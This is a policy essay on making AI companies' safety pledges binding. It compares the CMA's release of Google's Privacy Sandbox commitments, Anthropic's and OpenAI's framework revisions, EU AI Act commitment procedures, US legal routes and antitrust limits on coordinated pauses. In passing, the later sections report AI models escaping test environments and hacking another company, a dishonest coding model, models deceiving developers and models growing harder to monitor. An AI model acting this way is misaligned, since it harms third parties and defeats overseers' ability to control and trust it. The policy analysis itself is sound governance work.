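In its release decision, the CMA (2025) reasoned that all its concerns had depended on Google's plan to remove the cookies. If rivals kept the cookies, Google could not gain an advantage by removing them. If Google used the new tools to favour itself, the effect would be small, because few companies needed them. In tests, publishers earned materially less with the tools than with cookies, and fewer than 20% of sites had adopted the tool for running advertising auctions inside the browser. Keeping the commitments would burden everyone involved for "no material benefit".

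Five respondents answered that Google might change its mind again, as it had already changed its plans twice in nine months. They argued that its statements described its intentions at the time and did not rule anything out. One added that Google still had a commercial reason to remove the cookies. A trade association complained that the CMA was relying on "transient conditions" and voluntary restraint.

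The CMA answered that the legal test is whether the concerns arise now, not whether similar ones could arise again. It thought it could rely on what Google had told it because it can fine companies for false or misleading information. If Google revived the plan, the CMA could open a new case under the same act or under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which is aimed at the largest technology companies.

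This is a convincing reading of the statute, because hardly any company would qualify for release if the mere possibility of a relapse were enough to keep a commitment in force. But the threat of a fine for misleading information discourages Google from lying about its plans, not from changing them. A new case would also take time. The first took 13 months from the opening of the investigation to binding commitments. The CMA had time for that because Google had announced its plan two years ahead, but Google no longer has to give the CMA any notice.

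Deutsche Bahn's release from its commitments was safer because the market had changed. Its customers had signed up with other suppliers, and the railway could not simply take them back, whereas Google could reverse its decision with a software update.

Some respondents proposed a compromise. One publisher wanted the CMA to set thresholds that would bring the commitments back into force, but the CMA said it had no legal means to restore commitments once it had released them.

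However, a commitment that is still in force can contain a duty that applies only after a certain event. Google's limits on using personal data worked this way. The CMA could have asked Google to replace the whole package with a single duty to give notice and observe the standstill if it decided to remove the cookies. This would have required Google's consent, since the CMA cannot impose a variation. But the CMA has discretion over whether to release Google from its commitments, so it could have refused to do so until Google offered the replacement.

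The CMA considered retaining or varying the commitments in case Google reversed course, but rejected this because of the cost of compliance and monitoring. That cost is a good reason not to require two more years of quarterly reports and a paid trustee, but a much weaker reason not to keep a single clause that applied only if Google moved to restrict third-party cookies. Until then, the clause would have cost Google almost nothing.

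Even so, the original complainant, by then called the Movement for an Open Web, was pleased that Google had abandoned the plan the group had fought. MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* quotes the group's co-founder, James Rosewell, calling the release "a victory for the Open Web". The commitments may have helped by exposing the tools to public testing, although tools that earned publishers less money might have failed anyway.

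### How AI companies revise their frameworks

An AI safety framework also has to include rules for products that don't exist yet, and some of those rules will be wrong. AI companies correct their frameworks without asking anyone's permission.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets out how the policy can be changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up. The company publishes the new text, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a change until that day.

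This was the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic loosened the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic explained that criminals were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. It may well have been right, but because the change came so close to the release, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the risk or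 had found that it could not meet the original standard in time.

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally".

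Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead in building such a model. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. Anthropic judges for itself whether either situation exists, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know. In place of the old promise, it agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and it grades its own progress on those goals.

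OpenAI wrote its exception in advance. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible and stricter than anything in Anthropic's procedure, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

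### The case for revising and the case against

One defence of the revisions is that the early rules were badly drawn. A company that could never correct such rules would spend its effort on the wrong tests. Anthropic first required a full round of tests every three months, but moved to six after finding that the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped an early threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate on their own, after concluding that the abilities it had described did not justify the stronger safeguards. In July 2026 it rewrote its threshold for automated AI research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize".

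Anthropic's other defence is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster, for a total of about 5%. If one stops and the others carry on unchanged, the risk falls to 4%. Stopping makes the world less safe only if the other four become more than 25% riskier as a result, for instance because they win the first company's customers and then rush. That could happen, but Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate how likely it is, and the company says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

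The argument also fits some promises better than others, since competition is a better excuse for refusing to stop than for testing less carefully. Protecting model weights from theft reduces the risk whatever a company's rivals do, and Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its current protections.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the February rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic's right to revise the policy is a defense against the charge that it broke its word, but it also means that employees and officials who relied on the old policy had less protection than they thought.

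Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if it would be dangerous. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". She also objects that nothing stops a company from weakening its framework.

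The research organisation GovAI took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Both sides could be right about Anthropic's February rewrite, because the old promise may have been unwise and Anthropic may still have been the wrong party to decide that alone.

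### What a revision rule would need

| | Google's commitments | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The CMA | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | OpenAI |
| Notice | A public notice and time for comments | Publication by the day the change takes effect | A public announcement, with no minimum notice |
| Reasons | A published decision that answers objections | A list of changes, usually with explanations | Confirmation of the rival's release and an assessment of the risk |
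| Old rule applies until an outsider decides | Yes | No | No |

An AI company could adopt a better procedure and still be able to correct mistakes. It would give advance notice, perhaps 60 days as in Google's standstill, of any change that weakens a duty. Stricter rules could take effect at once. A mixed revision like Anthropic's in February would count as weakening a duty, because new reports don't replace a promise to stop. With 60 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to announce its narrower security standard in March 2025, well before Claude Opus 4 was ready for release.

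The company would also say which fact had changed and give its evidence. A test may have stopped measuring the danger, a rival may have released something reckless, or the company may have missed its own deadline. Anthropic already says it will try not to lower its published safety goals just because it can't achieve them. If it had to state its reason for every change, employees who knew of a different reason could object.

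Someone outside the company would then decide. The British test for a variation, under which the new text must still address the concern, is a good starting point. A company would pass easily if it replaced an outdated safety test with a better one, but to drop a promise to stop, it would have to show that stopping would itself increase the risk.

An outside body could also check the company's claims about its competitors better than the company can. Anthropic admits that it often can't tell how good its rivals' safeguards are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models from several developers, could compare their safeguards confidentially and might find that a rival was more careful than the company had assumed.

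The old rule would stay in force until the outside body decided. That body would need a deadline, or it could block a harmless correction by being slow. Google could have removed the cookies if the CMA had let 120 days pass without acting, and the same default would be reasonable for a change in how often a company publishes reports. But nobody can take back published model weights, so the old rule should stay in place if the body misses its deadline on a decision to publish them. The company would also need an emergency exception in case a rule became dangerous, for example by requiring it to publish details that would help an attacker.

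Companies would probably promise less if they could not easily withdraw. They could reduce this problem by giving each promise an end date, as Google did with its six-year term. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei called Anthropic's 14-day wait before capabilities research an experiment. If the company stated a trial period, outsiders would know how long they can count on the wait. When a promise does end, the company could remain bound to give notice before it resumes whatever the promise had prevented.

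The procedure would also have to cover changes to the procedure itself. Otherwise a company could abolish the 60-day notice and weaken its safeguards the same day. Unless a law or contract made the procedure binding, the company could still ignore it but could no longer describe the change as a routine update.

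## Legal routes that could make AI pledges binding

A company can ignore its own rules for changing a pledge unless a law or contract stops it. One law that could is the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", the legal term for the large-scale harm the most capable models might cause. The EU presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect their models from attackers.

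The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer. If the developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93(3) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

### Article 93(3) and the antitrust procedure

Christoph (2026) observed in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this mechanism closely resembles antitrust commitments. The outcome is nearly the same, but the steps before and after it differ.

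Under Article 9 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), the Commission can make a company's antitrust commitments binding only if it already intends to order an end to a violation, and the company offers them in response to concerns the Commission has set out. For an AI model, a dialogue with the developer is enough, so the AI Office can negotiate about a danger before it has evidence that anyone broke the law. This is useful when the technology changes quickly. But if there are no charges, the developer and critics of its offer may not know what the offer has to fix.

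The developer still risks enforcement if it offers no commitments. The Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for specific safety measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings in urgent cases with initial evidence of a violation. The 2026 accord was not backed by any threat of this kind.

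Article 93(3) requires neither a market test nor a monitoring trustee. The Commission could still consult outsiders, and a developer could offer to pay for a trustee, as Amazon did. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which is a strong alternative to a trustee. Under the July rules, it can demand the same access that the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code, and can make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' work.

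The developer can object to an expert's independence but does not nominate the candidates. When the Commission assesses independence, it considers the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. These terms are stricter than those for a trustee, but an evaluation examines a model at one point in time, while a trustee can watch a company for years.

The AI Act has no rule for reopening a case after a commitment under Article 93(3), but the July rules fill most of this gap. The Commission can reopen proceedings if a developer breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, if the model's systemic risks change significantly, or if measures the Commission requested prove ineffective. Article 9 of the EU antitrust regulation has no ground for ineffectiveness, so Microsoft could have kept a useless commitment until its term ran out. It is unclear whether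 the ineffectiveness ground in the July rules also covers measures that the developer itself offered.

The EU added a second commitment procedure in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The procedure covers AI systems, the finished products that people use, rather than the models inside them. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the Commission now supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms.

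Under Article 75b, a company can offer commitments during proceedings about such a system. The grounds for reopening proceedings match those in antitrust law almost word for word. The AI Office must give reasons if it rejects an offer as inadequate.

| | Antitrust (Article 9) | AI models (Article 93(3)) | AI systems (Article 75b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Commission intends to order an end to a violation | A structured dialogue | Proceedings about a system |
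| Who may offer | The company under investigation | The developer of a model with systemic risk | The company under investigation |
| What the offer must do | Meet the Commission's stated concerns | Reduce a systemic risk in the EU | Ensure compliance with the AI Act |
| Market test | At least one month | Not required | Not required |
| Monitor | Often a trustee | No trustee required; the Commission can evaluate the model | No trustee required; the AI Office has inspection powers |
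| Reopening | Changed facts, a breach or misleading information | A breach, misleading information, changed risks or ineffective measures | Changed facts, a breach or misleading information |
| Fine for a breach | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Probably none for the breach alone | Yes |

### Whether a broken commitment is punishable

The last row matters most for a company deciding whether to keep its word. *Article 101*, also in the European Commission's official text, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show that the developer intentionally or negligently did one of four things:

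- infringed the relevant provisions of the AI Act;
- withheld information or documents, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure the Commission requested under Article 93;
- denied the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Breaking a binding commitment is not on the list. The Commission might argue that a commitment is a "measure requested under Article 93", since the same article covers both. But a developer offers its commitment in a dialogue that takes place before the Commission requests a measure, and an offer is hard to describe as a request. The July rules also mention requested measures and binding commitments separately.

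The Commission might instead rely on the first ground, because a developer that breaks its commitment may also have failed in its general duty to reduce systemic risks. The Commission would then have to prove the underlying violation, which it does not have to do when a company breaks an antitrust commitment.

Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that kept a demanding commitment would presumably pay less for some other violation. This rule affects the size of a fine the Commission can already impose, but does not create a new reason to impose one.

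The newer procedure for AI systems strengthens this reading. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, breaching binding commitments is itself grounds for a finding of non-compliance, as is breaching the Act. When EU lawmakers wrote this rule for AI systems in July 2026, they did not add one for models. A court might still side with the Commission, since a binding decision with no penalty would be odd, but courts usually want a clear legal basis for a fine.

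Suppose a developer promises to test its models only in environments without an internet connection, then connects one to the internet. The Commission could reopen the case, formally request the same safeguard and fine the developer if it ignored the request. The developer would in effect get a second chance. To avoid this, the Commission could turn the developer's offer into a formal request from the start instead of closing the case with a commitment. But it would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern, and the developer might offer less because it would no longer get a declaration that the case was over.

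### The Code of Practice

Developers have already made many promises in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the code, and signing is voluntary. The Commission and the member states have accepted it as an adequate way for developers to show they meet their legal duties. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires signatories to write a safety framework and follow it.

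The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Christoph describes Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed. Meta still has the same duties under the AI Act but has to show in some other way that it meets them. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

The code therefore gives a safety framework some legal effect without making it binding. The Commission cannot fine a developer simply for departing from the code. But a signatory that ignores its framework loses its easiest evidence of compliance, and would have to convince the AI Office that it had reduced the risk by other means. The Commission must also take promises made under the code into account when it sets a fine, as it must with binding commitments.

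A developer could include its 2026 accord pledges in the framework it prepares under the code. The AI Office could then ask for the auditor's findings, which the accord lets a company keep private.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had publicly used only the mildest of them, the power to ask for information.

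The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says that requests went to more than 30 companies on 1 September, and may be describing the same round. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find breaches that no customer would notice.

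The break-ins by AI models then gave the Commission a specific case to investigate. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson told companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

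Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, as reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not announced any evaluation, request for measures, binding commitment or fine under these powers.

If the Commission opens proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic would face an authority with a specific complaint and the power to fine them, and they could offer commitments to end the case. That would put them closer to Amazon's position than any AI company has been when making a safety pledge. A clause on isolated test environments would be an obvious commitment to offer.

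The companies also have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers such escapes. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act extends that far. The companies will offer less if they think this defence is strong.

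They may also doubt that the AI Office can sustain a long case. Christoph describes it as significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that the unit supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 staff by 2030. He compares its position with the Commission's when it began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of their duties taking effect. It imposed no fines in the first year, but companies began to take the law more seriously. A group of nonprofits and researchers has urged EU leaders to go further with the AI Act and build the capacity to verify what developers report, such as their use of computing power.

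### American routes

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 93(3). Several existing laws and agreements each cover part of what AI companies have promised.

| Route | What it can reach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's safety framework and its statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
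| Federal deception law | Promises that mislead customers | Usually no fine for a first deception; $53,088 for each breach of a resulting order, at the 2025 rate |
| Securities law | False or misleading statements that matter to investors | No fixed limit on investors' damages |
| OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general | OpenAI's governance and safety decisions | No set fine |

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

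California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making safety frameworks binding. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold. A developer that needs less computing power to build an equally capable model could stay below the computing threshold.

Each covered developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or about how it manages such risks. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

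SB 53 turns a company's promise into a legal duty but lets the company decide how much to promise. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. She describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic can therefore break its more detailed policy without necessarily breaking the framework that the law enforces. The law's ban on misleading statements may still help, because it also covers statements about managing catastrophic risk that a developer makes outside its official framework.

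A developer can also weaken the framework without anyone's approval, though it has to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

The OpenAI and Google releases that Gallagher criticised came after SB 53 took effect, but xAI released its dishonest coding model before then. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards in its framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. No penalty is publicly known for either the OpenAI or the Google release.

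The summer's break-ins show another limit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A model that hacked another company and hurt nobody might fall into neither category.

The penalty is also small. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but it is unclear whether a month without a required safeguard would count as one violation or thirty.

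Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Both laws may also face a federal challenge. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal duty to publish safety frameworks.

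### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company that deceives its customers, including one that breaks a public promise. It has often done so over privacy promises. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had shared information users had been told they could keep private. The settlement carried no fine, but it put Facebook under a 20-year order. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

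An AI pledge could become binding in the same two steps. If a developer advertised that it tested every model for biological risks and then skipped a test, the FTC could bring a case and obtain an order requiring the tests. Skipping another test would then violate the order and could lead to large civil penalties. The order could also require an independent assessor, as the FTC's order against Facebook did.

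The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. It generally presumes that explicit claims matter, especially claims about safety, but a developer could reply that businesses don't choose a coding assistant based on its biological tests. The wording of a pledge can also make deception harder to show, because a company that says it "will aim to" convene a board committee has promised very little, and one that reserves the right to change its framework has told customers that it might do so.

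The FTC's own priorities may be the larger obstacle. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. No FTC case over a frontier safety pledge is publicly known.

### Securities law

Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalise the company. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so investors can now rely on its safety statements when they buy its stock. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, which also signed the accord, have been listed for years.

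Securities law can apply to statements about safety, as it did in Boeing's case. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although it knew of a safety problem with the flight control system. A second crash followed. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors, without admitting wrongdoing.

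The SEC can seek about $1.2 million for each of the most serious violations, or the company's gain from the violation if that is larger. Damages in private lawsuits depend on how much investors lost. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, damages from even a modest fall in the share price could exceed every other penalty in the table.

Promises with specific time limits are the easiest to enforce under securities law. If an executive told investors that Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait before capabilities research, knowing it had not, the statement would be false. Judges often dismiss claims over vague assurances, such as having "robust" controls, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

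But securities law protects people who lose money on shares. Investors might welcome the news that Anthropic had skipped the wait, since it could then release its next model sooner. They would have a claim only if the share price fell when the truth came out, perhaps because customers left or a regulator stepped in. A broken promise that increased both the danger to the public and the company's profits might not harm investors.

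Securities law gives employees a financial reason to speak up. The SEC rewards whistleblowers if it collects more than $1 million in penalties, so an employee who could prove that a company had lied to investors about a safety test might be paid for taking the risk.

### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI made the American AI promises that most resemble antitrust commitments. In 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Because a nonprofit controlled the business, the plan concerned the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, who are responsible for protecting charitable assets. Either could have sued to stop it.

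In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. In safety and security decisions, those directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee could require the company to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own framework allowed the release.

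The bargain worked as Polo and Rey's model would suggest. OpenAI needed something the two officials could withhold, so it accepted limits that no company accepted in the 2026 accord. As in the antitrust cases, the officials did not have to prove that OpenAI had broken the law. Nobody ran a formal market test, although a coalition of California nonprofits had campaigned against the plan for months.

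Neither agreement sets a fine for a breach. An attorney general would probably have to ask a court to order OpenAI to comply or to remove directors who had failed in their duties. That could be a severe remedy if OpenAI broke a structural promise, for example by disbanding the committee, but it would be poorly suited to a single skipped test. Critics have questioned the foundation's independence, but neither attorney general has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the conditions.

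This route is hard to repeat because other developers have no charity behind them that a state could supervise. An official could still use the same approach whenever an AI company needs approval, such as for a merger, a government contract or a large data centre.

### Bills before Congress

Several proposals in Congress aim to replace this patchwork. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Mills reports on a fourth, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, which would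 set up a permanent AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million over a year. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass.

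### Promises that rivals make together

All these routes bind one company at a time, but some safety promises are useful only if several companies keep them. In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement on those terms could be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. An agreement between rivals not to develop or release products for six months is, in form, an agreement to limit output.

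Felstead uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk depends on how the pause is designed. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, the others stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. Anthropic made this kind of decision when it delayed training its next model for six weeks. A formal agreement to pause carries the highest risk. A middle option is for each company to sign its own contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, much as a direct agreement would.

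Rivals will trust a pause more if they have committed to it in writing, can check on each other and can punish anyone who cheats. But a prosecutor would use the same features to prove that an agreement existed.

The companies could argue that they were preventing a catastrophe, but courts may not accept this. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Felstead concedes that judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because its worst risks fall on people who are not party to any sale. A company would still risk years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

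White House support would not be enough to protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known of their programme and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. The 2026 accord is less exposed than a pause would be, since auditors and internal controls do not limit what the companies sell. It would become more exposed if the signatories used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

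### Separate commitments to an authority

Separate commitments to an authority would avoid much of this risk if each company negotiated alone, made its promise to the authority rather than to its rivals, and remained bound whatever the others did. Without an agreement between competitors, Section 1 would not apply.

The protection would weaken if the companies first agreed among themselves what to offer, and it might also weaken if each accepted only because it knew the others would. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients, and the distributors then imposed similar restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had acted together, although there was no direct evidence that they had spoken to one another. An authority that wanted several developers to pause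 should therefore set the terms itself and negotiate with each one separately.

This is a practical problem because a developer that fears losing the race will not promise to stop unless its rivals stop too. Each developer could instead promise to pause if the authority found that a certain ability had become too dangerous, whichever company's model had shown it. One company's failed test could still halt another's work, but a public body would make that decision on published grounds.

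In the United States, such an arrangement would be safest under a statute. Felstead notes that if Congress required developers to stop at a certain threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Without a statute, the Department of Justice and the FTC could use their planned guidance on collaboration between competitors to explain how they would treat a safety pause. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

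Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission could already hold a separate dialogue with each developer and make similar commitments binding on all of them. The developers could not agree on their offers beforehand, because EU competition law prohibits agreements between rivals to limit output. Even if the commitments were binding, the Commission's strongest threat is to remove a model from the European market, and a developer willing to give up European sales could keep training elsewhere.
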